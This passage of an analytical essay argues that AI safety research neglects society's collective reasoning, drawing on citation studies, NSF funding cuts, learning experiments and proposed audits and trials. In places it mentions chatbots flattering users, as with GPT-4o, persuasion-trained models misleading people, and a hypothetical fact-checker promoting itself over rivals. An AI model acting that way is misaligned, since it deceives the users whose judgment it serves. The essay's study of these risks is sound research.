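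In this group, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same field. Roytburg and Miller also found that a chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

The fields do seem to be separate, but less so than the headline figure of 83.1% suggests. About 51% of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both fields. The 83.1% is consistent with the study's separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) only if the calculation excluded these mixed authors or assigned each to one field. The method also makes co-authors' labels more likely to match, because both get the keywords of any paper they write together. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for that.

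Roytburg and Miller call the connection between safety and ethics research fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from a few people co-authoring with many others and has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

None of the 12 conferences specializes in human-computer interaction or misinformation, so the study can't show how far safety researchers are from the people who study users' judgment most directly. Researchers can also read one another's work without writing a paper together.

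### Is it a technical problem?

Safety researchers could say that public reasoning is a social problem, which they can't solve by retraining a model. Hendrycks and colleagues drew a similar line in their 2021 agenda. They "strongly support" research on policy, privacy, fairness and ethics, but "for purposes of scope" they discuss only papers about creating safe systems. This explains which earlier work they reviewed, but not which problems they chose. For the problems in AI's surroundings, they say they kept to machine learning experiments because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers.

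Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint, which they call the scoping argument. Engineers find it hard to turn some demands of AI ethics, such as justice or inclusivity, into changes to a model. A demand for "better public reasoning" would be at least as hard to act on.

These harms have partly technical causes, though. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that optimizing models for user satisfaction can produce flattery and make opinions more uniform, and safety researchers know how to study training methods. Hendrycks and colleagues also proposed AI advice for political leaders, even though that problem is partly social. They described their list of hazards in AI's surroundings as incomplete and suggested that tools for auditors and for cooperation might be added. They could have added the public's reasoning too, so scope only partly explains the omission.

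### Do other fields have it in hand?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that political scientists and researchers of online platforms have long studied the dynamics behind these risks. Leaving the topic to them makes sense if they have the means to study it, but the US government has withdrawn much of its support for such work since 2025.

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on free speech. Bainbridge quotes its claim that the government had violated Americans' speech rights "under the guise of" combating misinformation. MeriTalk reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF) cited this order when it ended grants on misinformation and disinformation. According to Nextgov's *NSF begins terminating select grant funding* (2025), the agency said it would not support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe free speech by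 advancing a "preferred narrative".

The misinformation grants were among several hundred active awards that NSF ended that April (The New York Times, *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*, 2025). Marshall Van Alstyne's team at Boston University, for example, lost a grant to study how to encourage social media users to verify the sources of their posts (The New York Times, *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants*, 2025). That project was close to collective epistemics because it was about the habit of checking claims rather than any particular claim.

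The cuts then reached social science in general. NSF's directorate for the social, behavioral and economic sciences made only 91 new grants in fiscal 2026, compared with about 800 in a usual year, and none in more than 30 subjects, according to *Where to even begin?* (Haldane, 2026). *IMHO* (Widder, 2026) puts the fall in NSF's social science funding at 40% over two years, although Congress had said no directorate should lose more than 5%. In August 2026, NSF announced 12 new funding opportunities, none of them in this directorate (COSSA, *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility*, 2026). NSF also hadn't replaced the departing staff who manage the directorate's grants (The Transmitter, *Future unclear for U.S. federal funding of cognitive science*, 2026).

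NSF plans to close its social science directorate in fiscal 2027. Researchers sued in November 2026 to prevent the closure (Spitalniak, *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*, 2026). The directorate supplies nearly two-thirds of federal funding for basic academic research in its subjects (Raw Story, *Trump admin sued over 'crushing blow' to science*, 2026).

*美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Nature* story, reports that by August 2026 most of the few remaining grants were for work on AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, while political science and sociology had received none. Researchers in the funded subjects might still find out whether an AI assistant weakens one reporter's judgment, but political scientists and sociologists are the ones who would study how the press and the public correct mistakes together.

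Some researchers also faced lawsuits. A court dismissed a suit that accused disinformation researchers of censorship, but in July 2026 Masnick argued in *disinformation research* that the suit itself had by then worked as censorship.

All of this concerns one country, and mostly one agency. Private funders and other governments may continue to support this research, and AI companies do some of it themselves. But while a safety researcher in 2021 could reasonably assume that American social scientists would work to protect the public's reasoning, that assumption is now risky.

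### Severity and measurement

Anyone who thinks AI could kill billions of people has an obvious reason to work on that first. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of safety research emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks", where long-tail risks are rare but extreme events. A gradual decline in judgment only partly fits this definition, because it is long-term but not a rare event.

Ethics researchers often argue that speculation about extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, many of them in marginalized groups. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Damage to collective epistemics may be neglected whether the priority is preventing extinction or fighting injustice, because it looks mild next to extinction and has no identifiable group of victims to defend.

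Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues answer the argument from severity by saying that a society needs working institutions to govern dangerous AI. If voters and regulators reason badly, they may also handle the catastrophic risks badly. This seems plausible, but the strength of the reply depends on how much worse they would handle those risks, and nobody has a good estimate of that. A more modest reply, which doesn't depend on such an estimate, is that even if extinction is the more important topic, another project on a crowded problem may achieve less than one of the first projects on a neglected problem.

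The difficulty of measurement is probably a stronger reason for the omission, because it's much easier to score a model's answers than to observe a population. But in their 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues list "good judgment" and "human autonomy" among the values that are hard to define and measure. They conclude that researchers will have to face this difficulty, since AI systems will otherwise optimize whatever is easy to count, such as clicks. Their argument is about what AI systems should aim for, but it is also a good reply to safety researchers who test only what is easy to score.

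### Politics, customers and careers

People often disagree along party lines about what counts as misinformation, so a field that studies it can look partisan even if it tries not to be. This gives safety researchers who want governments of all parties to listen to them a reason to avoid studying it.

Much of the research wouldn't require taking political sides. A study could count how many reporters notice a wrong drug dose in a draft, or how many readers of a mistaken article ever see the correction. But neutral methods may not be enough to protect a project's funding. Van Alstyne's team lost its grant even though people of any party can check their sources.

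Companies also have to consider what their customers want, which isn't always what is good for their customers' judgment. A newspaper's reporters would probably prefer an assistant that corrects their drafts to one that makes them look for the errors first. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o only after the flattery had become conspicuous. A slow loss of skill is harder to notice, so it wouldn't put a company under the same pressure.

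Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to tempt AI companies to take shortcuts on safety. They compare this to the 737 MAX, for which Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep up with its competitors. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. This kind of commercial pressure can explain why a company might not adopt a remedy, but it doesn't explain why university researchers haven't looked for one, since if anything it gives them more reason to look.

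The career explanation has the least evidence. Roytburg and Miller blame the divide between safety and ethics partly on separate conferences, funding and university departments, and describe a high "social and professional cost" of crossing it. However, they measured who works with whom, not what happens to researchers who cross the divide. Careers plausibly matter, because a doctoral student can test a dozen models in a few months, whereas following reporters' skills takes years and the cooperation of their employers. Surveying safety researchers about how they chose their topics would be a simple way to check.

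### What "safety" should cover

There is a reasonable case for keeping the fields separate. Someone who is good at detecting deception inside a model may be bad at running a study in a newsroom. A narrow definition of "safety" also makes it harder for companies to misuse the term. If it covered everything good for society, a company could advertise a news-literacy campaign as progress on safety while neglecting its tests for dangerous capabilities.

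Another argument for separation is political. Governments of any party want to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If the institute that tests for this also published findings about how well voters reason, one party might come to see it as an opponent and cut its budget. The NSF cuts show that this can happen to researchers.

Roytburg and Miller argue that the split carries over into policy, leaving a government that relies on either side's guidance with an incomplete picture. According to them, major international reports on AI safety have concentrated on technical control and given little attention to bias, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics cover fairness at length but offer few technical solutions and don't deal with catastrophe.

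Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for a "broad portfolio of defenses" against the risks of AI. Aligning models is only one part of this portfolio, and they call societal resilience the most neglected part. They favor this approach partly because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, so society can't rely on every model being well behaved.

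Kapoor and colleagues classify responses to AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the institutions and habits that slow its effects. Many leaders of AI companies take only AI's power seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Defenders of existing professions and rules often take only the institutions and habits seriously. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both seriously, and call this position the "missing quadrant". Research on collective epistemics fits there quite well. Researchers start from the idea that AI could change how millions of people reason, but also that newspapers, schools and courts will affect how much damage this does.

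Kapoor and colleagues called resilience neglected while announcing STABL, a new nonprofit that will work on resilience among other things, so they have an interest in making that claim. They present it as part of their worldview and don't compare spending on different defenses. Resilience also covers much more than reasoning, so work on it can leave out the public's ability to correct errors, as the Singapore Consensus mostly does.

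Even so, a separate organization may be the best answer to the worry about politics. A group like STABL could study how newspapers catch mistakes without putting anyone's weapons tests at risk. But the work can stay divided between fields only if AI developers are willing to help such a group. They could supply a version of the assistant that makes known errors, or reveal how often different newspapers get the same answer.

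## Research that would fill the gap

If an AI company did supply newspapers with an assistant that made known errors, researchers would still have to decide how long to watch the reporters, what to measure and which result would be reassuring. Five research programs would cover most of what the separate fields miss:

| Program | Question | Outcome to measure | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long randomized trials | Do people reason worse after months of using AI? | Accuracy on new problems without AI, weeks after access ends | People drop out or use AI anyway |
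| Tests across models | Do popular chatbots make the same mistakes and leave out the same points? | Shared errors, and the share of users who would hear each point | Someone has to decide which points matter |
| Training for later benefit | Can a chatbot learn to leave people better informed, and not just pleased? | Users' accuracy or approval some time later | The results arrive late and are noisy |
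| Tools for public reasoning | Do shared notes, AI mediators and records of sources help groups find the truth? | Accuracy of the groups' conclusions | Few people would seek the tools out |
| Indicators for a whole society | Is the public getting better or worse at correcting errors? | How long errors last, and how many nobody finds | Nobody agrees on the measures |

Yang and colleagues look for solutions in AI system design, human-AI interaction, institutional reform and wider incentives. Trials and training research could improve the design of chatbots and how people use them. Public tools and indicators also need institutions to run them, and companies currently have little incentive to pay for either.

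### Long trials of people's reasoning

Short experiments point in different directions. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 1,222 people in the United States solved fraction problems or answered questions about a text. Some had help from GPT-5 for most of the session and then lost it. In the larger of the two fraction experiments, people who lost the help solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone throughout. In the reading experiment, the figures were 76% and 89%.

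Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A week later, working without AI, students who had been free to use it scored 3.9 percentage points higher on a test than the others, who averaged 50%, and also wrote better essays. Their earlier, AI-assisted essays were no more alike than the other students' essays.

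The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues had loaded the solutions into their assistant, and most people in the larger experiment on fractions said they had mainly used it to get answers. The undergraduates most often asked AI to explain concepts, which left them more time for reading. Their gains faded if they had AI do the writing, though only about 9% of the AI users used it solely for that. The effect may also depend on what people already know. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones.

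None of this shows what happens over months. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed people for four weeks. Talking to an AI improved their judgments of news items by 21% at the time, but their unaided judgments of new items got 15.3% worse over the study. Trattner points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) that the study had no group without AI, so it can't show that AI caused the decline, which might have come from boredom instead.

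Researchers can at least take AI away from people who are used to it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users who would accept $40 a week to stop, and blocked their access to more than 30 AI assistants. Those blocked for 14 days became slightly less lonely than those blocked for one day. Two weeks after the block ended, they also felt more competent, but the researchers did not test whether they were.

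The study also shows how such a trial can go wrong. People who couldn't imagine doing without AI for $40 a week never entered it, and they may be the most dependent. About 76% of the 14-day group answered the final survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group. If the people who struggled most were the most likely to drop out, the remaining answers would make abstinence look better than it was.

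### One study in full

Trattner has designed a protocol for testing whether people who check claims with AI can later check new ones without it. A six-month version could recruit 1,600 adults and assign them at random to four groups, each of which spends an hour a week on its task:

- **Answer first:** an AI gives its verdict on a news claim and explains it, and then the participant judges the claim.
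- **Evidence first:** the AI shows the evidence and asks for a judgment before giving the same verdict.
- **Practice:** participants check the claims themselves using the same sources, and then learn the right answers.
- **No practice:** participants do something unrelated.

The AI should be wrong about some claims, so that the study also tests whether people notice the errors. Participants could use other AI as usual outside the study, since few would give it up for six months.

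Two weeks after the last session, and again three months later, everyone judges 40 new claims, half of them false. They can search the web, but software blocks chatbots and AI summaries. The researchers draw each person's claims from a pool of 400, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual claims.

The main outcome is the difference in accuracy between the answer-first group and the practice group. The researchers also have to decide in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, say 3 percentage points. A result that merely fails to reach statistical significance doesn't count against the worry, because a small or careless study would produce one too. Following Trattner's rule, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie within 3 points of zero:

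| Answer-first score minus practice score (90% interval) | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| −1.9 to +1.5 | Counts against the worry, since any loss is probably unimportant |
| −6.7 to −3.3 | Supports the worry |
| −3.2 to +0.2 | Settles nothing |

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and the groups are in fact equally good, the study needs about 274 people per group to finish (2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × 12² / 3²). That would give it an 80% chance of producing a result like the one in the top row. Zhao and colleagues kept 71% of their participants until the final survey, so 400 per group should be about enough. Trattner recommends simulating the study first, because claims vary in difficulty just as people vary in ability, and the formula doesn't account for that.

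The answer-first group could score lower than the practice group because practice improved people's skills, not because AI weakened them. Comparing the answer-first group with the no-practice group, which spent the hour on something unrelated, would help distinguish these explanations. If the answer-first group scored higher, people had learned something from using AI, though less than from practice. If it scored lower, that would be much stronger evidence of damage.

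The same data could show how well people judge claims collectively. Each claim would get about 28 judgments from each group, so the researchers could draw panels of 11 people from each group and see how often the majority was right. If people in the answer-first group did as well individually as those in the practice group but their panels did worse, they would have learned to make the same mistakes as one another. The results would count against the worry about collective epistemics only if the panels did equally well too.

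This study would still cover only one skill over half a year. Marchal and colleagues warn that lost skills may take years to show up, and that AI changes fast enough to make any long study out of date. Researchers can't avoid that, but they can keep a copy of the AI they tested and repeat the study with a newer one.

### Shared errors and missing viewpoints

Existing tests show that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, but these tests usually count every model equally, even though some have more users than others. Suppose three chatbots have 60%, 30% and 10% of users, and only the least used one mentions the fourth cause of a recession. A third of the chatbots would include that cause, but only 10% of users would hear about it.

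A regular audit could put the same questions to all the popular chatbots, many times each, and weight the answers by how much each chatbot is used. For factual questions, the auditors would report how often most users would get the same wrong answer. For open questions, they would report what share of users would hear each relevant point. They should also ask people the same questions and check ordinary search results, because a point missing from every chatbot might be missing elsewhere too.

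The auditors would have to decide which points are relevant. Experts who disagree could write the list together, including any point that either side thinks matters and both accept as accurate. This would probably work for a recession, but it would be harder where people disagree about what counts as evidence. Marchal and colleagues note that standards of evidence differ between cultures. They describe research on models that present several acceptable viewpoints, but also the concern that widely used AI could silence minority views even when its developers try to be fair.

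Marchal and colleagues also suggest testing a system in a simulated social network of AI agents before releasing it. For example, researchers could have one agent try to delete evidence of a historical event and see whether the others notice and restore it. This test has the right unit of analysis because it examines whether a network corrects an error. But as in other simulations, agents that run on similar models may all miss the same deletion.

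### Training for what people know later

Chatbot developers mostly train on ratings that people give right after reading an answer. A developer could instead reward a chatbot when its users answer a question on the same topic well a week later without using AI. It could also ask users to rate the advice a month later, once they have seen how it turned out. The second method suits personal decisions, which have no correct answer, but it works only if users find out when the advice was bad.

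Some indirect evidence suggests that a chatbot trained this way would behave differently. In the larger fraction experiment, people who had asked for hints later solved 76% of the problems on their own, compared with 65% for those who had asked for answers. The groups started out about equal, but people chose how to use the AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* suggests that a system could encourage a first attempt, delay its help or give only part of a hint. Neither study trained a model to do this.

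Delayed results are a poor training signal. Suppose one version of a chatbot raises users' chance of answering a question correctly a week later from 50% to 55%. A developer would need about 1,560 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily compare two versions this way, but it couldn't tell which single answer had helped. It might solve this by training a second model to predict from a conversation what the user will know later, and using those predictions as the reward.

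The reward model that made chatbots more persuasive works in much the same way. Turning a persuasion system into a teaching system mainly means changing the target from agreement to accuracy, and anyone can change it back. Whoever writes the later test also decides what counts as accurate. If a company's test had a question on whether its own products were safe, the training would reward persuading users that they were.

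In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes tracking this danger by comparing how well an AI persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything at all. A new method that improves both equally has only made the AI more persuasive. The essay also suggests testing people on a topic after they have talked to an AI about something related, since people who then do worse may have been misled by statements that were each true. Both tests need trusted answers, so they work best on questions that are already settled.

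Marchal and colleagues would like AI to support people's reasoning rather than replace it, for instance by asking what they think of an essay's structure before offering to write it. They accept that users who only want an answer may find this irrelevant or pedantic, and they don't know how much extra effort is right. They suggest that AI should by default add context that matters to society but leave control with the user, apart from a few fixed limits such as refusing to incite violence. They also imagine a market in which people choose between AI systems with different approaches.

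Letting people choose makes paternalism less of a problem, but it could bring flattery back, as could OpenAI's plan to offer several personalities. A reasonable compromise would be for the chatbot to ask what the person is trying to do. Someone studying for an exam has a reason to want hints, while someone converting a recipe to metric units doesn't. Researchers could test whether people stick with a teaching mode they chose themselves, and whether they still approve of the choice after the exam.

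### Tools for public reasoning

Other proposals change what people see around a claim rather than changing the chatbot. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) builds on Community Notes, a system on the social network X that lets users correct posts or add context to them. A note appears only if people from across the political spectrum find it helpful. Bots have recently begun writing notes under the same approval process. Forethought proposes extending the system to the rest of the internet, and estimates that a bot's note on a short post would cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers.

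If a note is shown widely only after people on opposite sides rate it helpful, no official has to decide what is true. But a correct note may never appear if it embarrasses one side, and a note rated helpful may still be inaccurate. To find out whether AI-written notes improve people's judgment, a platform could hide them from a random group of readers, then ask all readers about the claims a few weeks later. It should also ask about new claims without notes, in case readers have begun to assume that anything without a note is true.

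The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, helps a group find common ground. Each member writes an opinion, and the system drafts statements that everyone might accept, then revises them after members criticize them. In the team's experiments, participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's more often than not, and groups became less divided.

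A group can agree on a wrong answer, however. In the town voting on a bypass, one resident knows that the road would cross the water supply. A mediator looking for words that everybody can accept might leave this out because nobody else mentioned it. Researchers could test for this by giving each member of a group a different piece of evidence, so that the group can find the right answer only by combining the pieces. They would then compare how often groups succeed with the machine, with a human mediator and with neither.

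Forethought also proposes tools that rate sources or trace claims:

- **Reliability records** would show how often a politician's or pundit's past statements were accurate and their predictions came true. On controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users pick the sources they trust as judges, but then two people could see opposite ratings of the same politician.
- **Provenance tracing** would let a reader follow a claim back through its citations to the original data. It could reveal, for example, that ten articles all rely on one small survey.
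- **Highlighting of misleading rhetoric** would mark loaded language and misquoted studies as people read. At 2025 prices, Forethought estimated that this would cost at least $1 for an hour's reading, and possibly hundreds of dollars.

Marchal and colleagues want similar tracing for AI agents, which would carry secure digital credentials and sign whatever they produce. They note that a signature shows who made something, not whether it is true. Tracing could also expose people to surveillance, and if only some companies took part, people could use a missing signature to cast doubt on genuine material. They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", in which libraries and universities would protect collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have checked.

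Adoption may be the biggest problem for all of these tools. Forethought concedes that they do the most good when many people use them, and that most people won't seek them out. One way around this is to build them into platforms and browsers. Another is to give them to experts, whose work can then benefit everyone else, as weather satellites help people who never look at satellite data. Forethought expects the largest benefit to come from changing what speakers say, because a politician who expects every false claim to appear with a correction has a reason to make fewer of them. That is plausible, but politicians whose voters distrust the tool might attack it instead.

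### Would stronger AI solve the problem anyway?

Work on these tools now might be a waste if future AI can build all of them in an afternoon. AI forecasting supports this view, since bots caught up with professional forecasters largely because general models improved. Forethought's 2024 essay accepts the point and recommends focusing on problems that more computing power won't solve by itself and that companies aren't already working hard on. One example is finding out which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when they can't check the answer.

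Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that model quality was the main bottleneck two years earlier, but that many useful tools could now run on existing models and the bottleneck is the lack of a serious effort to build them. Forethought has no trial results to support this, and its own earlier sketches suggest that attracting users could be harder than building the tools. Still, the claim fits examples such as software that checks whether an article describes a paper accurately, which doesn't need an exceptionally capable model.

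As AI takes over more of the development, Forethought expects the bottleneck to move again, this time to computing power, people's trust, and ways to tell whether a tool is good. Stronger AI helps least with the last two. Forecasts can be checked against what happens, but no later event shows whether an explanation clarified an idea or only felt satisfying. If people train AI to produce explanations they like, they may get very persuasive ones that mislead them without anyone noticing.

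People could also come to trust the wrong tool. An early, mediocre fact-checker might become popular, recommend itself and disparage better rivals. This is an argument for starting work on these tools before AI can do everything, and Forethought wants early tools to be open to outside inspection so that people can settle disputes about which ones to trust. But starting early also means that people will know least about the first tools to become popular. Randomized trials comparing people who use a tool with people who use none, run before the tool spreads, would reduce that risk.

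### Indicators of a society's epistemic health

Even if every trial succeeded, a government would still want to know whether the public as a whole was reasoning better. Marchal and colleagues call measuring collective epistemic health an "open problem". They suggest following users over long periods and tracking how shared stores of knowledge change when a new AI system arrives, but don't propose a particular measure.

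Some candidate measures are fairly easy to collect. Researchers could record how long errors last in encyclopedias and news archives, how often scientists still cite retracted papers, and what share of an article's readers see its correction. They could also test a random sample of the public every year on new claims, with and without AI. Several independent bodies should publish several measures, because no single one would be enough. A newspaper could shorten its average correction time by fixing typing errors quickly and ignoring serious mistakes, and a government might prefer whichever measure made it look good.

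Errors that nobody has found are harder to count, but their number can be estimated the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team checks an encyclopedia and finds 60 errors, and a second team, working separately, finds 50, of which 30 are also on the first team's list. The second team found half of the first team's errors, so it probably found about half of all the errors, which makes about 100 in total. Together the teams found 80, so about 20 remain undiscovered.

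The method works only if the teams miss different errors. If both rely on the same chatbot, they might find 45 errors in common instead of 30. The same calculation then gives a total of about 67, of which the teams have found 65, so the encyclopedia seems to have almost no errors left. But it could still contain any number of errors that the chatbot doesn't detect. A society can measure how many mistakes AI leaves behind only if some people can still find them without it.
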